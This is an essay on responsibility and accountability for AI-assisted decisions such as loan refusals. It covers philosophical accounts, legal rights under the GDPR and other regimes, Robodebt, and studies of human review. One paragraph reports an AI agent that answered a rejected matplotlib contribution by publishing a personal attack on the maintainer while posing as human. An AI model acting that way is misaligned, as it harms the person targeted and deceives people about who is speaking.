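When a self-driving lorry crashes, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users may all have contributed to the accident. In Kiener's example, Carol's software speeds up a self-driving vehicle when the sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the vehicle's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip wet roads badly. One foggy day the software speeds up the vehicle, the tyres slip and the vehicle crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

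Carol and Dan are both answerable because both contributed to the crash and both had obligations to guard against crashes. Each is answerable for the whole crash, because nobody can divide a single death into Carol's part and Dan's. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Each person is also answerable for the whole outcome if each contribution would have been enough alone, as when two assassins' bullets hit one victim simultaneously.

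Kiener does not hold people answerable for a harm if their faults played no part in causing it. Suppose Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up and crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's fault never took effect. Anyone who contributed to a harm is answerable, however small their share, though the size of that share may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first.

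On this account, the applicant can ask several organizations to answer for the decision. The credit bureau put another woman's missed payment in her file, the scoring firm used it, and the lender refused her. All three contributed to the refusal, and each plausibly had a duty to guard against judging people on the wrong records. The developer's responsibility is less clear, since its model processed the file correctly.

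Kiener thinks this abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The dilemma seems overstated, at least for lending. By his own account, victims may approach some people before others. The applicant has good reason to start with the lender, because it refused her and can reverse the refusal. Replying to her is also a lighter burden than punishment.

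A more serious objection is that answers from people who are not at fault do not fill the responsibility gap Matthias described. If 40 people worked on the lorry and each truthfully says that they did their best, the parents have 40 answers but nobody to blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if responsibility is needed as well as missing. He doubts that anyone would need blame if there were a fair system for demanding answers, unless those answers revealed a fault. Vallor and Vierkant are less optimistic about serious harms. They imagine a self-driving car that ploughs through a homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and think a corporate fine without targeted blame would not satisfy the victims. The objection matters less to the applicant, who mainly wants her file corrected and her application reconsidered.

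### Volunteering to answer

In earlier work, Kiener proposed a remedy for those who do believe in responsibility gaps. People involved in developing or using an AI system could make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, even after the harm, much as people take on an obligation by promising. The lender's head of credit might tell the applicant, "I will answer for this decision," and the applicant could then hold her to it. A stranger could not do this, because the offer would mean nothing to the person harmed.

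Kiener thinks the strongest objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by claiming it. With his later theory, he can reply that the head of credit was already answerable, and that by volunteering she lets the applicant question her without unfairly singling her out. But this reply works only for people who accept that someone can be answerable without being at fault, and on their view there was no responsibility gap to fill.

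Another problem is that, in practice, those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer to answer. Employers could make answering a condition of certain jobs, but a lender might then give the job to a junior employee with no power over the cutoff, making that employee a crumple zone by contract. Vallor and Vierkant make the related criticism that Kiener's proposal doesn't fully address why it matters who bears responsibility.

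### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant call the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility "a red herring" in the debate about AI. Stereotypes, tiredness or hunger can influence people's choices without their noticing, although Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. If imperfect control and knowledge were enough to remove responsibility, people could rarely hold one another responsible for anything.

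Vallor and Vierkant justify holding people responsible by its effects. Following the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they argue that demanding answers and expressing blame can make people more responsible over time. This works because both sides are vulnerable, since one person can suffer from what the other does, and the other can feel the force of the complaint. Software feels nothing, but Vallor and Vierkant think the bigger problem is that the people around it are often shielded too, because large organisations divide the work so that few of them have to face anyone they harm.

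A small-town loan officer who turned down a neighbour might meet her in a shop the next day. The engineer who adjusted the scoring model will probably never hear of the applicant, and a better audit log wouldn't change that. According to the University of Edinburgh, a project that included Vallor and Vierkant published an answerability handbook for organisations in 2025 and built a prototype AI tool for dialogue with the people affected. Such a tool could give the applicant more information, but it would narrow the vulnerability gap only if someone at the lender had to respond to what she said.

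The main difficulty is that Vallor and Vierkant's objection to the older conditions also applies to their own. They set control and knowledge aside because people have the same problems without AI. But tax offices and insurers shielded their staff from the public long before they used AI. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that AI worsens this shielding, but they accept that it also worsens the problems of control and knowledge.

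Making decision-makers more vulnerable to the people they affect isn't always better. The law protects judges from lawsuits by the losing side partly so that fear doesn't distort their rulings. A lender's staff should have to hear applicants' complaints, but shouldn't fear them so much that they approve loans people can't repay.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use mathematics to argue that some groups of people and AI systems leave responsibility that no member can bear. They compare the result to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of fairness requirements, but acknowledge that theirs holds only within a particular model. Any legitimate division of responsibility has to satisfy four axioms:

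1. *Attributability*: only those whose own actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: nobody's share can be greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one member's share must reach a set minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems respond to each other. In one invented example, a diagnostic AI informs a treatment AI, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic AI. Each AI has an autonomy score, which multiplies how far it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their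 shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), so they can reach 1 only if:

Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth belongs to nobody. In the hospital example Λ is only 0.175, and in an invented trading firm it is 0.621, just below the limit. The theorem doesn't apply where there is no loop, so a lender whose model reads a file once and passes on a score can't cite it as a reason not to answer the applicant.

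The result depends heavily on the axioms. The contradiction requires all of them except Non-Vacuity. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome. If only 80% of the responsibility has to be assigned, the limit for a loop of three rises to 0.73.

Kiener would reject two of the axioms. In his examples, a lorry driver is answerable for a death he couldn't foresee, and Carol and Dan are each answerable for a whole crash, so their responsibility doesn't add up to 1. The legal rule that Tibebu and Shemtaga cite in support of Completeness makes each of several defendants liable for an entire harm, so two defendants' shares would add up to 2, not 1.

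Satisfying the axioms would not guarantee anyone an answer either, because the AI systems count as members of the loop. In the hospital loop, if Λ were 0.6, the doctor could bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility and the two AI systems would have to bear the rest. The theorem allows this division, but only the doctor could answer the patient. The theorem also leaves out the manager who bought the systems, because it concerns outcomes that, by definition, nobody outside the loop affects. Adding members makes responsibility easier to assign under the theorem, since the limit rises to 0.9 for a loop of ten, whereas Thompson's problem of many hands suggests that adding people makes it harder.

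The proof seems flawed because it relies on the inference that people who lack information about an AI system can't foresee the outcome. If a system refuses 95% of applicants, anyone who knows that figure can predict a refusal with 95% confidence without knowing how the system works. The researchers also tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups. As they acknowledge, these tests check only the model's internal consistency, so they wouldn't show whether it describes real systems.

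### Why practitioners find AI unaccountable

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, asked when accountability for AI is impossible however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with professionals, 13 with a technical perspective, seven with a legal one and seven with a sociotechnical one. They sorted the obstacles into 20 themes and counted the passages that supported each. The table shows seven of the themes.

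| Obstacle | Passages in the papers | Passages in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The system is opaque | 54 | 16 |
| Laws or rules are unclear | 18 | 38 |
| Practitioners don't know or use the standards | 0 | 20 |
| Responsibility is spread across organisations | 24 | 24 |
| Responsibility is spread within one organisation | 25 | 23 |
| Profit or speed takes priority | 23 | 20 |
| People portray AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | 27 | 4 |

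Scholars wrote most about opacity, but the interviews contained more than twice as many passages about unclear rules as about opacity. The counts don't show how common each problem is, since one talkative interviewee could supply many passages. The team also conducted the interviews for a broader project, and one researcher coded all of them, although the others reviewed the results. Still, the figures suggest that a fully transparent model would leave many of the obstacles in place.

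There are also technical obstacles. One engineer said that in ordinary software it is clear that, for example, line 300 of a file caused a problem, but with AI it is hard to point to one person. Others said that nobody can put an algorithm in jail. Nguyen and colleagues treat AI's inability to experience punishment as something no reform can change, and suggest making people liable or restricting where organisations use AI. They accept that many of the other obstacles could be removed. For example, an organisation can name a responsible person, and a legislature can clarify a law.

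They also applied their themes to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February 2026 one such agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. It presented itself as human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it, so the maintainer had nobody to question. But a person had set up the agent and could have prevented the attack. A rule requiring agents to carry their operator's name would have helped more than a new theory of responsibility.

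The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. This total should be read with some caution because any current AI system would meet several of the conditions. For example, one depends on whether the system is a natural person, which no AI system is.

### Whom the public holds responsible

Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues studied how people react when hospital care injures a patient. As Cambridge Judge Business School reports, their first study compared injuries attributed to AI, a doctor or both. People held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to take legal action when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

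The second study compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI: letting the AI do the main task with limited oversight, reviewing a result it produced, or combining its advice with an independent assessment. When the doctor made an independent assessment, participants held the hospital significantly less responsible and were less likely to complain. The university's Institute of Metabolic Science describes the same pattern. Neither summary gives the number of participants or the size of the effects.

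These participants evidently thought someone was still responsible when AI was involved, and they didn't let blaming the doctor shield the hospital. Other evidence is less reassuring. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often pointed to developers and institutions. These findings are compatible with Choi and Kim's, because a doctor can get most of the blame while the hospital gets more than it would have without AI.

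Some doctors accept responsibility when the use of AI goes wrong. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026) asked who would be responsible in such cases. The largest group, 38%, chose the clinician alone, and nobody chose the developer alone. Including those who chose shared responsibility, 86% held the clinician at least partly responsible, 41% the hospital or health district, and 38% the developer. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026), a review of earlier research, found that patients, by contrast, were uncertain whether developers, hospitals or clinicians were responsible for AI errors.

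The Cambridge summary suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. If doctors assess each patient independently, this description is useful information. If they don't, the hospital could receive fewer complaints about the same care, and a doctor who had no time to check the AI's diagnosis would appear to be in charge of it. Public beliefs about responsibility can depend on how an organisation describes its work, so they are a poor guide to who should answer.

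### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tests these theories on a system that was simple enough for anyone to understand. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned the same amount each fortnight. If this suggested they had been overpaid, they had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

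Averaging income over the year goes wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13. Her average income is A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that reduces benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bill her for A$2,600, although she owed nothing.

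Officials controlled this rule, could have changed it at any time, and had good reason to know it was wrong. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. The government did not concede that a debt based on averages alone was unlawful until that November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. It later agreed to repay about A$720 million, and in 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

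Responsibility for this failure could be assigned, but for years nobody with power over the debts had to accept it. Matthias's argument doesn't explain the failure, because people in government met both the control and knowledge conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem doesn't explain it either, because a fixed formula has almost no autonomy.

The problem of many hands explains part of the delay, because ministers, lawyers and officials in two departments all had a role. In Kiener's terms, there was an abundance of answerable people, but someone who received a debt notice could usually reach only a website or a call centre. The Royal Commission, which heard more than 100 witnesses, showed that many people can be held answerable when a forum can compel them to give evidence. But no government could hold an inquiry on that scale for each disputed debt.

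Vallor and Vierkant's account fits the case well. The scheme did not rely on machine learning, yet the people who designed and defended it were largely insulated from those who received its letters, many of whom were poor and frightened of the debt.

Robodebt shows that people can struggle for years to get an answer even about a system that isn't opaque. But Carney could identify the error because anyone who knew the rule could check it with simple arithmetic. If the government had used a complex model to estimate debts, people would have faced the same reluctant departments, and their lawyers would have found it much harder to prove what was wrong.

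## Legal rights to an explanation, a human review and an appeal

People who received a Robodebt notice could rarely reach anyone who had to defend it. A refused loan applicant in the European Union (EU) has stronger legal rights. She can find out whether a computer decided her case, get an explanation, request a human review and dispute the result. These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018; the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026; and the AI Act. Each law applies under different conditions, and she may have to send requests to more than one company.

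### Getting the file

Article 15 of the GDPR, which applies whether or not AI is involved, would help this applicant most. It lets people ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The applicant can write to the lender, the scoring firm and the credit bureau, which normally have a month to reply. The bureau's copy would show her the other woman's missed payment. She has nothing to request from the developer, because it never had her file.

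She first has to know that these companies were involved. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about automated decision-making, but companies usually do this in a privacy notice that few people read. The Consumer Credit Directive requires notice at a more useful time, since a lender that refuses someone credit must tell her promptly. If the lender assessed her by automated means, it must also tell her that she can have a person assess her case and how to contest the decision. If it refused her because of a credit database, it must identify the database.

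### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The lender could argue that Article 22 doesn't cover its refusal of the applicant because an employee confirmed it, and the scoring firm could argue that it only supplied a number. In Germany, a woman known as OQ faced the scoring firm's argument after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the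 factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court.

The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could already be a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answered that it is one if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

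1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring firm wouldn't have to explain the score and the lender couldn't, because lenders generally don't have the information. The refused applicant got much the same answers when she asked the lender and the scoring firm about her score.

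Under the judgment, a score that plays this determining role is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody invokes the prohibition. SCHUFA's most likely exception was based on German law, which sets conditions for using credit scores, but the German court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with Article 22.

The ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid the law by having an employee formally approve each decision. If employees refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below the score cutoff, the score still determines the result. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the law to apply. If employees read bank statements and approved 40 of every 100 applicants below the cutoff, the scoring firm would have a reasonable argument that it hadn't decided anything. An applicant can't easily show how much the score mattered, because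 only the lender knows how often its staff depart from it.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later.

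### What the explanation must contain

When Article 22 covers a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. Recital 71, in the GDPR's introduction, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals aren't binding. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no such right. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the binding articles implied one, because people could not use their other rights without it.

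In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU resolved the dispute in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. The firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

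The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that she needed this because Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the calculation is complex, the firm must explain it concisely and intelligibly, and in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used.

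An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU, however, held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

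A good explanation for the refused applicant could be short. It could list her income, the missed payment and her recent move, and say that she would have passed the cutoff without the missed payment. If the model is just a sum of three terms, the judgment doesn't seem to stop the firm from giving her the formula as well, since the court objected to *complex* formulas sent without a usable explanation.

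The words "actually applied" rule out a justification the firm invents later, but they don't give the applicant a way to check that the explanation is true. CK's expert had recommended that the firm also hand over a list of other scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could compare them. The CJEU did not require this. It held that CK could check the accuracy of her data by getting a copy, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the good score it sent her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

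This division suits the applicant, whose problem is an error in the data. It would help her less if the file were correct and the firm had described its model dishonestly. The firm can still choose which true counterfactual to give her, so it may leave out the missed payment.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could tell CK nothing more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law supported this position with a general rule against access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU rejected that rule because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case, and a national law can't fix the result in advance.

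The firm must instead show the data protection authority or the court the information it wants to protect, and that body decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. A judge could, for instance, privately examine other customers' scores to check whether the firm treated CK as it claimed.

This seems a fair compromise between the firm and the person it scored, but it can take a long time, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for years, as CK did. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. The company added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK had to sue again, and the CJEU's answer came more than five years after her first victory. The Vienna court still had to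 apply it.

### Reaching a person who can change the result

When a company relies on a contract or consent for its automated decisions, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least three rights: to obtain human intervention from the company, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must provide the same protections, according to the SCHUFA judgment. But the GDPR doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the company, and it sets no standard for the review.

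The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed human review in draft guidance in March 2025. Under the draft, as PPC Land describes it, reviewers need real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it.

If the score is itself the decision, as in the SCHUFA judgment, the scoring firm is the controller that must provide human intervention. Its staff could correct the applicant's score but not grant her a loan.

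Under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can demand a clear explanation, give her point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if an employee confirmed the refusal, because the processing only has to be part of the assessment. The directive takes effect through each member state's own law, doesn't cover mortgages or loans above €100,000, and doesn't require a lender to change its decision.

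### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right covers decisions with a human in the loop. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

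In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise the rules were late (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The National Law Review reports that the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those used for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The delay does not seem to apply to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the rest of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also states that the changes do not affect the dates of other obligations, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application beginning in August as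 planned.

A lender could still argue that Article 86 does not yet cover credit models. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so no credit model would legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 along with those sections but did not. Both readings are plausible, so although Article 86 is formally in force, it is unclear whether it covers a loan refused today.

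The postponement certainly affects Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or supports decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty among those with a grace period. For more than a year, people may therefore have a right to an explanation of an AI decision while no one has a duty under the Act to tell them that AI was involved.

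Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for a borrower. It may matter more to a worker whose manager dismissed him partly because of an AI rating, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use at its start date unless their design changes significantly. A simple formula written entirely by people probably isn't AI under the Act's definition, so Article 86 would not have helped someone with a Robodebt notice.

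The table compares what the applicant has to show under each European rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must respond | What she can demand | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | An organisation holds data about her | Lender, scoring firm and credit bureau | A copy of the data and correction of errors | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, including a score on which a lender relies strongly | Whoever made that decision, possibly the scoring firm | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
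| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Automated processing in a credit assessment | Lender | An explanation, a chance to give her view and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant, harmful decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | Lender, as deployer | An explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, but no review | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is disputable |

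### The United States

An American lender has to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not it used a computer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, require the lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't tell her only that she didn't reach the qualifying score, so "Your score was 580 and our cutoff is 620" would break the rule.

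The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to describe the factors it actually considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying whether she had moved too recently. She might also read "missed payment" and assume it refers to one of her own bills that she had paid late.

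A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender, if it used a credit report, to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Even if the agency corrects the file, the lender has no general duty to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

The American approach has an advantage over Article 22, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that a computer decided her case, or know which company to ask and what to ask it. But it gives her no right to have a person review the decision, which some states have tried to add.

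Colorado went furthest with its AI law. As passed in 2024, the law entitles people to a statement of the principal reasons when they are refused a loan, job or home with the help of high-risk AI. The statement must include how the AI contributed. People can also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Industry opposed the law, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while they considered changes.

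California's privacy agency adopted rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, including lending. People can ask how the technology reached a decision about them and can often opt out of its use. A business may refuse the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

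These rules may do little for a refused borrower. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that financial companies collect under federal law, so an applicant could have a stronger claim against an employer that rejected her by algorithm than against a bank. A business can also avoid the rules by having a person who understands the output analyse it and other relevant information before deciding. That would be a good result if the person really did the analysis.

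### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by computer alone in most circumstances. They need stronger grounds if they use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

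In return, they have to tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British applicant therefore keeps most of the rights that Article 22(3) gives a European one, but has lost the general prohibition, which protected even people who never complained.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which should stop companies from avoiding the rules by having a person approve everything. But the SCHUFA and CK judgments came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider them but need not follow them, and a British scoring firm can still argue that it makes no decisions.

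Older consumer law gives the applicant a more direct way to get the error corrected. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, she can learn which credit reference agency the lender used and ask the agency to correct her file. If it refuses, she can have it attach a statement of up to 200 words giving her side, which future lenders will see. She can also complain about the lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

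### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by its French counterpart, the CNIL. The fine is the largest under the GDPR for automated decisions. Uber suspended drivers temporarily when its software flagged possible fraud, and suspended or removed them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions with significant effects because a blocked driver can't earn money on the platform.

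PPC Land reports that the conduct took place in 2018–2022 and that the authority also faulted Uber for not telling drivers enough about how the decisions worked. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR. It was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the maximum. Uber has appealed.

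The case shows that regulators can enforce Article 22 against a very large company, and that a group can achieve what a single driver probably couldn't. It began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. But the fine came six years later, about four years after the conduct ended. None of it goes to the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. The fine also doesn't establish which of them had committed fraud.

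The case was also relatively easy because nobody at Uber looked at the decisions. The authority would have had a harder case against a company whose employees spent a few seconds on each one. The fine may also be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would bring EU law closer to the British approach.

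### How many people appeal

A right to contest a decision helps only the people who use it. PPC Land reports on a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Many who do know will decide asking isn't worth the trouble.

The best figures on what happens after a refusal come from American health insurance. Patients there have a stronger right of appeal than borrowers, because the insurer has to reconsider a refusal and an outside reviewer can often overturn it. The table shows 2023 figures for two large groups of patients, compiled by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

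| | Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for people over 65) | Plans sold on HealthCare.gov |
|---|---|---|
| What insurers refused | 6.4% of requests to approve treatment in advance | 19% of claims for care within the plan's network |
| Refusals that patients appealed | 11.7% | Under 1% |
| Appeals that changed the result | 81.7% | 44% |

The Medicare Advantage shares were nearly the same in 2024. Out of every 1,000 refusals in those plans, about 117 led to an appeal, and about 96 of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The other 883 refusals stood without review. On HealthCare.gov, fewer than 10 in 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, and at most four or five were overturned.

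The 82% success rate for appeals in Medicare Advantage can't be treated as the error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Still, if only one in four of the 883 unchallenged refusals would have been reversed on appeal, that would be about 220 people, more than twice as many as won. The figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't, so they measure how well a right of appeal works rather than how accurate the insurers' software is.

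These numbers suggest that only a small share of wrongly refused borrowers will get a review under the Consumer Credit Directive. A lender that wanted to find its mistakes could review a random sample of refusals without waiting for complaints.

### Whether the explanations are good enough

Some researchers doubt that current technology can produce the explanations European law calls for. In 2024, Benjamin Fresz and colleagues compared the methods of explainable AI with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The main shortcomings were that the methods can produce inaccurate explanations of what the model did and rarely indicate how reliable an explanation is. *Against Explainable Artificial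 Intelligence In Law* argues more broadly that law needs justifications rather than explanations.

The CK judgment answers part of this criticism. The court didn't require any particular technical method, and a company can test how a change in the data would have affected the result by rerunning its own model, without using an approximation that might be wrong. The court also treated the explanation as a means of contesting the decision, so an explanation that a person can't use that way should fail even if it describes the model perfectly.

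The demand for justification is harder to meet under these laws. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to learn that her recent move lowered her score, but not clearly to learn why the lender thinks it fair to count a move against anyone. She can raise that question when she contests the decision, though none of the European rules expressly requires the lender to give a reasoned reply.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

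Human review also depends on the reviewer noticing when the computer is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

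An explanation doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some participants also saw an image highlighting the features the model had relied on, which could have revealed that these were irrelevant. Their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the small difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

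Other evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each call. A software fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. The staff didn't know about the fault but were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, and could see that the score didn't fit.

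The difference in information probably explains much of the contrast. The radiologists and clinicians were judging the same images as the AI, so they had little independent reason to reject a confident suggestion. The hotline staff knew things that the score might not reflect. However, assessing a call about a child is a different task from reading a mammogram, and the studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only plausible.

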